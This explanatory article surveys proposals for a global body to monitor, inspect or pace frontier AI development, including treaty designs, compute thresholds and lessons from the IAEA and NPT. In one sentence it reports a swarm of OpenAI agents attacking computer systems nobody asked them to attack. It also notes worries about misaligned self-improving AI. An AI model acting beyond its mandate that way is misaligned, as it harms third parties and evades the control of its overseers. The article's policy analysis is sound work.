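# Proposals for a global body to oversee and pace frontier AI, and why competition has held them back

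## What a global AI oversight body would do, and how the idea arose

A global AI oversight body would be an international institution with a mandate to monitor the development of the most capable AI systems and, in some proposals, to restrict it. Heads of AI companies, UN officials, researchers and governments have proposed such bodies since 2023, but none exists as of December 2026.

### Frontier AI and who builds it

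"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to fixing a program, while a specialized system does one, such as spotting tumors on a scan. A model loses the "frontier" label as better ones appear.

The 2023 proposals use "superintelligence" to mean systems smarter than humans across the board, which today's models are not. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, uses the word the same way and points out that a US executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "super intelligence" so broadly that it covers everything "artificial intelligence" already covered.

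Developers train a frontier model rather than writing its behavior by hand. In pre-training, the first stage, they feed an enormous body of text, images and other data to a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good answers, which takes less computing but a lot of human labor. The final connection strengths are called the model's weights. A company cannot recall its weights after publishing them, which is one reason to oversee development as well as the finished products.

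Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. People measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a hundred million billion billion operations), according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy's summary of the same report. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations do it.

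The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, estimated the compute of five of the largest developers, all American or American-owned. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. The growth is clearer, with OpenAI's total rising about seventeenfold in two years.

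China has the only other large group of developers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Compute is even more concentrated, with 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Private firms produced 91% of the notable models in 2025, so companies make many of the decisions an overseer would care about, such as when a model is safe enough to release.

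The supply chain for the chips is narrower still. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. According to the United Nations panel, each has at least 80% of the world market for its step. Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use.

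An international inspectorate is conceivable only because of this concentration. Inspectors would face a short list of companies and very large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Counting chips would not reveal who is training what, however, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to work other than frontier AI, by Epoch AI's estimate. Bengio and colleagues also describe two techniques that make capable models less dependent on giant data centers: training spread over several sites, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps developers who are behind catch up cheaply.

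### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. By 2008 researchers already had a comic-book word, "foom", for the leap in ability that might follow, according to Der Spiegel (2026). Developers began to publish measurements only in 2026.

They do not all use the term for the same thing. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply it to the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and write, "We are not there yet." Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive applied it to the partial loop in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, which is consistent with the earlier statement.

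The data concern the partial loop. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic believes this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity. A more informative measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with every model, which must make code that trains a small AI model run faster without breaking it. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that sets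 its own questions by March 2028.

The models are weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore depends a good deal on which moments were selected. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also reported outside doubts about the forecast.

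The case for urgency holds even if AI systems only partly automate AI research. While people do the research, their numbers and working hours limit how fast capabilities grow. As AI systems take over more of it, the limit shifts toward the supply of compute, and the time between generations of models could shrink. Legislatures and treaty negotiators would not speed up to match. Favaro and Clark note that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build. They also worry that small flaws in a model's aims could compound as it helps to build its successors, until developers no longer understand their own models. They concede, however, that the slowest step in any process caps its overall speed. Human review of code, for example, has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Even the people measuring progress are uncertain how much faster it would get.

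Many developers accepted the argument. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a "real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expects that the present pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong, but that extra time would be valuable now. As reasons, he cites self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer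 systems that nobody had asked them to attack. AI companies have an interest in making their products sound formidable, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism, but these developers are also asking for limits on their own work.

### Assessing, setting standards, inspecting, restricting

The word "oversight" runs together four tasks that require quite different powers.

Assessing evidence means gathering what researchers know about AI systems and reporting it to governments. This requires experts and a budget, but no right to enter anyone's premises. The UN's scientific panel, made up of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, does this work. *AI explained*, from the UN information service UNRIC, describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The *International AI Safety Report* also does this work, under a mandate from the countries that attended a 2023 summit at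 Bletchley in England, as Bengio and colleagues explain.

Setting standards means agreeing on how to test models, which incidents companies should report, and what counts as an adequate safeguard. A forum can write standards even if it has no way to check who follows them.

To inspect a developer, an oversight body would need a right of access to its models, training records or data centers, which may hold information the developer would prefer to keep private. The body could also restrict developers by forbidding them to train a model above some threshold (a measured level of compute or capability at which a rule begins to apply), release it, or advance faster than an agreed rate. Such restrictions require authority over companies, which in practice means the consent of the governments that host them.

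The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers set their own risk thresholds without standardized evaluation or external verification. The panel's role is to assess, not inspect, so it can report these problems but has no power to demand the missing data.

The proposals differ from existing forums by calling for inspection and restriction. An early example, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, included both. It called for "something like an IAEA", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For any AI project above a threshold of capability or compute, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict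 deployment. Other proposals go less far. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries, led by Finland and Norway, suggested exploring an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, as Komaitis (2026) described in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. This institution might be able to inspect AI systems, but a power to convene states is much weaker than a power to restrict companies.

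No international body has the power to inspect frontier AI development or to restrict it. Fragments of both tasks exist at national level, largely by the companies' consent. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a White House accord of September 2026 advocates similar steps for the whole industry. The accord is "morally binding" and provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) observed in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. "The brakes sit with a handful of AI companies," and with the few governments that host them, Nighat Dad, a digital-rights lawyer, told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

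### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: AI researchers and technology figures call for a six-month pause on AI experiments, according to Watson of the Hudson Institute.
- 22 May 2023: OpenAI's leaders propose an IAEA-like authority for superintelligence.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley summit commission an international report on AI safety.
- 2024: The UN's 193 member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, according to Stokel-Walker.
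- August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic publishes its report on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).
- 6–7 July 2026: Delegations from 163 countries attend the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
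- September 2026: Leaders of more than 30 countries sign the Finnish-Norwegian call.
- 23 September 2026: Executives of three leading AI companies brief the UN Security Council, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump sign the White House accord.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

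## The kinds of body that have been proposed

The proposals differ in how many of the four tasks (assessing evidence, setting standards, inspecting, restricting) they give to an international body rather than to national governments. They also differ in who may join and in what obliges the body to act, usually a training run above some amount of compute. Some proposals predate the present alarm about superintelligence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an intergovernmental organization that would start as a forum for debate and take on regulation as support grew. According to the paper, binding powers would suit the job better, but governments would not grant them until they knew what the organization was for, who would belong and what it would regulate.

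### Panels, inspectorates and laboratories

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the options into four models. The mildest is a Commission on Frontier AI, a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate research for governments. Governments would probably nominate its experts. It would only publish reports, on its own timetable, so no training run would trigger action, whatever its size. Ho and colleagues thought a panel worth having in most circumstances but doubted that it could build a consensus, because there was so little research on the risks of advanced AI. The climate panel's latest assessment, by comparison, drew on 14,000 papers. Broad political representation would make consensus harder, since the field had no established science to limit the influence of governments' interests. The UN's scientific panel has since taken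 on much of this role.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. To monitor compliance, it could have states report on themselves, review each country's regulator, or send inspectors to large data centers. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an inspectorate, meaning an organization that sends inspectors. An inspectorate can enter only countries that let it in, so its members must include at least the states that host frontier developers. It would act when a project crossed a threshold or when it suspected a breach. Ho and colleagues expected difficulties because international standards take a long time to write, while a frontier model is outdated and widely available a year later. They also thought that states might refuse inspection for fear that inspectors would carry secrets to their rivals, and that agreement would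 get harder as inspection got more intrusive.

The remaining two models would build or study AI rather than regulate it. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or buy advanced systems and provide them to countries that could not otherwise get them. It would have no power to stop anyone from developing AI, but its members could offer access as a reward for accepting regulation, or use its systems to fix security holes in power grids and other infrastructure. However, a general-purpose system good enough for such work would be dangerous if misused, and wide access would make leaks more likely. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and advanced models for work on safety. It would depend on companies for the models, and it might draw scarce safety researchers away from the frontier laboratories.

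A joint laboratory can control AI development only if nobody else may do the same work. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed such a laboratory in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.) According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), only MAGIC could develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would create a similar laboratory for models above 10²³ FLOP and ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

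A single laboratory with the exclusive right to train frontier models would have no competitor to beat and so less reason to skimp on testing. But that right would depend on enforcing the ban on everyone else, which would require a separate body to find forbidden training runs and governments willing to stop them. This arrangement would also concentrate the most dangerous and most valuable models in one institution, whose members would have to agree on who may use them.

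### Certifying countries rather than companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. To qualify, a state would have to adopt regulations that meet the international standard and show that it can enforce them. The state's own regulator would oversee frontier companies, so that standards could be enforced without foreign inspectors and trade secrets would stay within the country. A state too small to run such a regulator could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

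In one proposal, a certified state would license frontier models that take more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operators of those data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

Certified states would penalize uncertified states by refusing imports of products whose supply chains include AI from those states, and they could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Similarly, the United States can already bar the airlines of a country whose aviation safety oversight falls below international standards. Trager and colleagues chose trade penalties partly because a 2022 study of international treaties had found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

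They also suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. International agreements are often weakly enforced because each government would rather leave it to others to punish offenders. Under this rule, a government that declined to punish outsiders would lose its own certificate, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement. The rule also makes the system brittle, because if a few large markets left, others could follow.

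The scheme has a large gap, however, because it covers only civilian AI and leaves out anything a state builds for its own military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues accepted this limit because private companies did most frontier development and arms control would take longer. That was reasonable in 2023, but a government could escape the standard by taking a project in-house, and the temptation to do so grows as frontier AI becomes more strategically important.

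### Four treaty designs

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty of the same type as the UN climate convention. States would first sign an agreement on shared aims and principles, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems, starting with safety. Because the protocols would be separate, a dispute over how to share AI's economic benefits, for example, would not delay the rules on catastrophic risk.

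The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems of negligible risk would face no common rules. Developers and users of systems with manageable risk would need a license under common standards. Only an international joint laboratory could build systems of higher but tolerable risk, and nobody could build systems of unacceptable risk until better safety methods existed. The protocol would have a council to make political decisions, a commission to assess risks, an agency to write standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory, and an adjudicator to settle disputes. A core group of states could begin, with the eventual aim of universal membership.

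Under this protocol, an estimate of risk triggers action, and compute is only one input to the estimate. Risk is closer than compute to what people worry about, and the tiers can stay the same as the technology changes. But tiers based on risk are harder to apply. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that methods for estimating a model's risk are at a very early stage, and they propose that regulators act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. As long as those estimates vary widely, this rule could push many systems into the upper tiers and turn the council into a forum for disputes about them.

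Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which a company that exceeded a compute threshold would face audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Because development would continue unless the institutes ordered a pause, the treaty should be easier to sign than a ban.

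The weak point is the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute, which has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report a disagreement about the burden of proof. The researcher Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends experiments that would persuade anyone, such as a trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply evidence of safety. If the tests are inconclusive, the training run would go ahead under the first rule but not under the second.

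The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, begins from a presumption of danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. They fear that an AI system whose aims conflict with human interests could cause human extinction. The draft contains numerical limits, which they describe as best guesses:

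- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.
- A training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval in advance from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

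The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, but nobody could build larger ones. The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, two years of unrestricted research would let developers do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes about 9 × 10²⁴ today.

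The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that would run the system day to day. The head of that body could change a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would forgo benefits from AI, surrender the American lead and give governments new powers they could abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks. The case is much weaker for anyone who thinks extinction is far less likely, or who agrees with Amodei that researchers need fairly capable models to learn how advanced AI goes wrong. The draft may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that limits on training would no longer suffice once someone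 had trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, because governments would then have to control how people run models as well. AI systems now do a good deal of the work inside frontier companies, so such a model is at least close.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that each state regulate its own developers, at first by requiring notice of large training runs and later by requiring companies to get its approval before they train or release a model. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to states the agency has not certified. The United States and its allies would also form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs.

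Access to chips is the incentive throughout Belfield's scheme. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the scheme would make much less sense if developers learned to train frontier models with far less compute or across many sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or even decades to build. If AI companies are right about recursive self-improvement, only the national rules are likely to be ready in time.

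### Where the limits sit

Most of these designs use a compute threshold because regulators can measure compute in advance, while nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. The proposed thresholds, many of them from the comparison by Scholefield and colleagues, span five orders of magnitude.

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | International regulation |
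| MIRI agreement | 10²² | Joint American and Chinese approval |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Joint laboratory only |
| Jurisdictional certification | 10²⁴ | National license |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ | Joint laboratory only |
| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Development depends on safety tests |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| Belfield's scheme | 10²⁶ | Extra scrutiny by national regulators |

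The thresholds would also move in different directions. Belfield expects his to rise, so that it covers only the few largest projects at any time. In most of the other proposals, the drafters expect to revise the threshold as algorithms improve, which in practice means lowering it. A rising threshold follows the frontier and keeps the burden on business small, but after some years it exempts models that would have alarmed its drafters at the start. A falling threshold continues to cover models at roughly the same level of danger, but it reaches more developers over time. Scher and colleagues warn that it would eventually have to cover consumer computers, which is one of their reasons for restricting research.

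### A training run outside the agreement

Suppose a company in a non-member state starts a training run above the agreed limit. It owns the data center, it bought the chips years ago, and its government is willing to allow the run. 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks, and 10,000 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

Nobody in that country would have a duty to report the run, so members would depend on their intelligence agencies, chip sales records and leaks. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate a data center with around 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. A strict limit is therefore harder to enforce against outsiders than a loose one, because a smaller data center is enough to exceed it.

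| Design | Who would know | Who would decide | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Its experts, if someone told them | Nobody | Describe the risk in a report |
| Inspectorate | Members' intelligence agencies, since inspectors could not enter | Its governing board | Publicize the case and ask governments to act |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member governments | Its members | Offer access to its systems in return for stopping |
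| AI Safety Project | Its researchers, if someone told them | Nobody | Study how to defend against similar models |
| MAGIC | Member governments | Member governments | Agree on sanctions, since the laboratory has none |
| Jurisdictional certification | Members' regulators and intelligence agencies | Each certified state, under its own law | Refuse the company's products and stop selling chips |
| CIGI protocol | Its agency, with members' help | Its council, on scientific advice | Apply sanctions and cut off compute |
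| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes, with members' help | The network of institutes, though it has no authority over the company | Ask for an audit and urge members to apply pressure |
| MIRI agreement | Mainly American and Chinese intelligence | Member states, led by the United States and China | Begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project |
| Belfield's scheme | Chip-exporting states, from a registry of chips | The same states | Stop selling chips |

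Most of these remedies would come too late to stop a training run. An embargo does not affect chips the company already has, and an import ban takes effect only when the company tries to sell something made with the finished model. The threat of such penalties can still work beforehand, because a government that values its access to chips and markets may forbid the run. The threat fails if the government values the model more, or if the company does not need foreign customers.

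Only the MIRI agreement provides for stopping the run directly. Its members promise to assist, or at least not to impede, reasonable measures against such projects in non-member states. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow governments to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means, as some have done against violators of arms-control agreements. Such action could start a war if the target were a nuclear-armed state or a close ally of one, so the threat is most credible against weak countries, which are the least likely to have a frontier developer.

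Members have much more power over the company if it rents its chips. Under the system Trager and colleagues propose, a data center in a certified state would have to refuse an unlicensed project. Belfield proposes that cloud companies report large foreign jobs so that the authorities could halt a training run that broke the rules. Since so much of the world's AI compute is in the United States, a company in a small country might well have to rent. These designs are better at denying outsiders the means to start a run than at stopping one already under way.

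### Who should belong

If every state belonged, the company in the example would have no haven. Universal membership would also give the body the strongest claim to legitimacy. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a small number of people in a handful of companies now make choices that could affect everyone, and an agreement among a few governments would only partly answer that objection. But every new member brings its own interests, and Trager and colleagues warn that contentious governance would make the body too slow to achieve anything. They are unsure whether the body they propose should be part of the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. States with weaker AI industries might also use the body to learn the secrets of stronger industries. Trager and colleagues would limit these problems by leaving inspection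 to national regulators and perhaps by reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two governments to bring in nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. The non-member in the example would then be a smaller state under pressure from the world's two largest economies.

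A two-member council would stop working when its members quarrel, and everyone else would live under rules they had no vote on. A university in Brazil wanting to train a medium-sized model could need written permission from both the United States and China, unless the technical body had exempted such work. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to join only if membership suits their security and economic interests, and they leave room for more seats on the council. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

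An allied coalition could probably start soonest. Its likely members control the most important steps in the chip supply chain, so they could supply chips to states that accept the rules and deny them to the rest. Trager and colleagues add that the option of forming a small group may help bring about a broad agreement, presumably because governments that hold out know the others can go ahead without them. Belfield's proposed public-private partnership would work through an allied coalition and leave agreements with adversaries to its last phase.

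China would then begin as the non-member, so the company in the example might belong to a nuclear power with a huge economy, its own chip industry and models less than a year behind the American ones. Chinese leaders would also find it hard to tell a safety rule that withholds chips from an attempt to hold their country back. Ho and colleagues note that clubs of aligned countries reach decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. A coalition could still write standards and license its own data centers without China. Pacing would be harder, because the members would be slowing down while their main competitor did not.

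### Who should set the pace

Any body with power over frontier AI needs a way to decide when development is moving too fast. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that scientists estimate how dangerous a system is and a political council decide how much danger to tolerate. Their model is nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to stay below one in 10,000 per year. Under the conditional treaty, the safety institutes would both assess a model and order the pause. The MIRI agreement would give the United States and China the final say.

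Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). In a citizens' assembly, members of the public, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate before making a recommendation. The global assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

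Landemore and Tang believe that companies and governments would do better by slowing down together than by racing, and that each keeps going because it cannot be sure of the others. If that is right, they could stop without being forced to, provided they had a way to check on one another and a witness whom all sides believed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Landemore and Tang reply that such evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, when the company being evaluated engages them and chooses the thresholds they apply. An assembly that belonged to neither side might be able to reassure both.

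Such an assembly would have no power over states, however. Its independence would make it credible but leave it with nobody to carry out its decisions. It could not enter a data center or withhold a chip, and in the example above it could only condemn the run. This is a serious weakness if any government would rather win the race, but less so if Landemore and Tang are right that governments already prefer to slow down, because a trusted verdict could then be enough to coordinate them. Even willing governments would have to admit evaluators before the assembly had any evidence to judge.

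Governments could instead attach an assembly to a body they have already given powers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list deliberative assemblies among the possible functions of their council. Citizens would advise on how much risk to accept, a question on which technical experts have no special authority. The council could still overrule the citizens, and member states would remain responsible for enforcement.

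## What nuclear and climate institutions show

Most of these designs copy an existing institution. OpenAI and Belfield modeled theirs on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Cass-Beggs and colleagues modeled theirs on the UN climate convention, and the scientific panels resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These institutions differ greatly in what they can make governments do.

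### The Baruch Plan and what replaced it

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control the raw materials for nuclear energy and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Permanent members of the Security Council could not veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, wanted a ban and the destruction of American weapons first, and controls later. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

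*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, also blames growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The order of the steps alone was probably enough to defeat the plan, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop its program and admit inspectors while the United States kept the world's only nuclear bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless think it matters that great powers discussed such a plan at all. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led people to take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

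The IAEA was much less ambitious. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not use this help for military purposes. It did not limit existing arsenals, although the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons by the time it opened in 1957. The IAEA's statute also guaranteed the agency some powerful backers, because 18 states had to ratify the statute before it took effect, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

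Belfield notes that the first safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made them general. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to work toward disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to keep others from getting them.

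The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for stopping the spread of frontier AI than for pacing it, which would require restraining the leaders. The treaty restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while the leading nuclear powers went on to build thousands more.

### How the IAEA checks a country

A Board of Governors with 35 member states runs the IAEA between its annual conferences. The statute reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the conference elects the rest by region. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto.

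Safeguards begin with an agreement between the IAEA and a state. The IAEA reports that 191 states had one in force in mid-2025. Under the standard agreement, the state declares all its nuclear material and describes every facility that handles it, including the layout, the amount and form of the material, and how it moves through the facility. A government that decides to build a new one must send preliminary information at once, so the IAEA can plan its checks before any material arrives.

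Each facility then keeps accounts of its nuclear material, much as a bank does for cash. Its staff periodically measure every item and list its type, quantity, form and exact location. The IAEA compares these lists with records of shipments and production, and with its own measurements. The accounts of plants that process powders and liquids rarely balance perfectly, so analysts have to judge whether a gap is measurement error or a sign that someone has taken material.

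Inspectors check the accounts on site by counting items, taking samples, examining the seals on containers and reviewing camera footage. They made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, according to the IAEA (2025). How often they visit depends on the "significant quantity" and the conversion time. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. The values below come from the IAEA's glossary.

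| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Same as plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

A bomb can be made with less material than these quantities. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The threshold is therefore partly a budget decision, although it looks like a purely physical one. Anyone who sets a compute threshold for AI will face the same budget pressure.

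Accounting works only for material that a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, some of it at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA began a review in 1993 that led to a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared. On such visits in 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, according to the IAEA. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force. When a state has both a safeguards agreement and a protocol, the IAEA can try to establish that it has no hidden material. The IAEA had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63 others, according to a statement by the EU (2026) to the IAEA Board.

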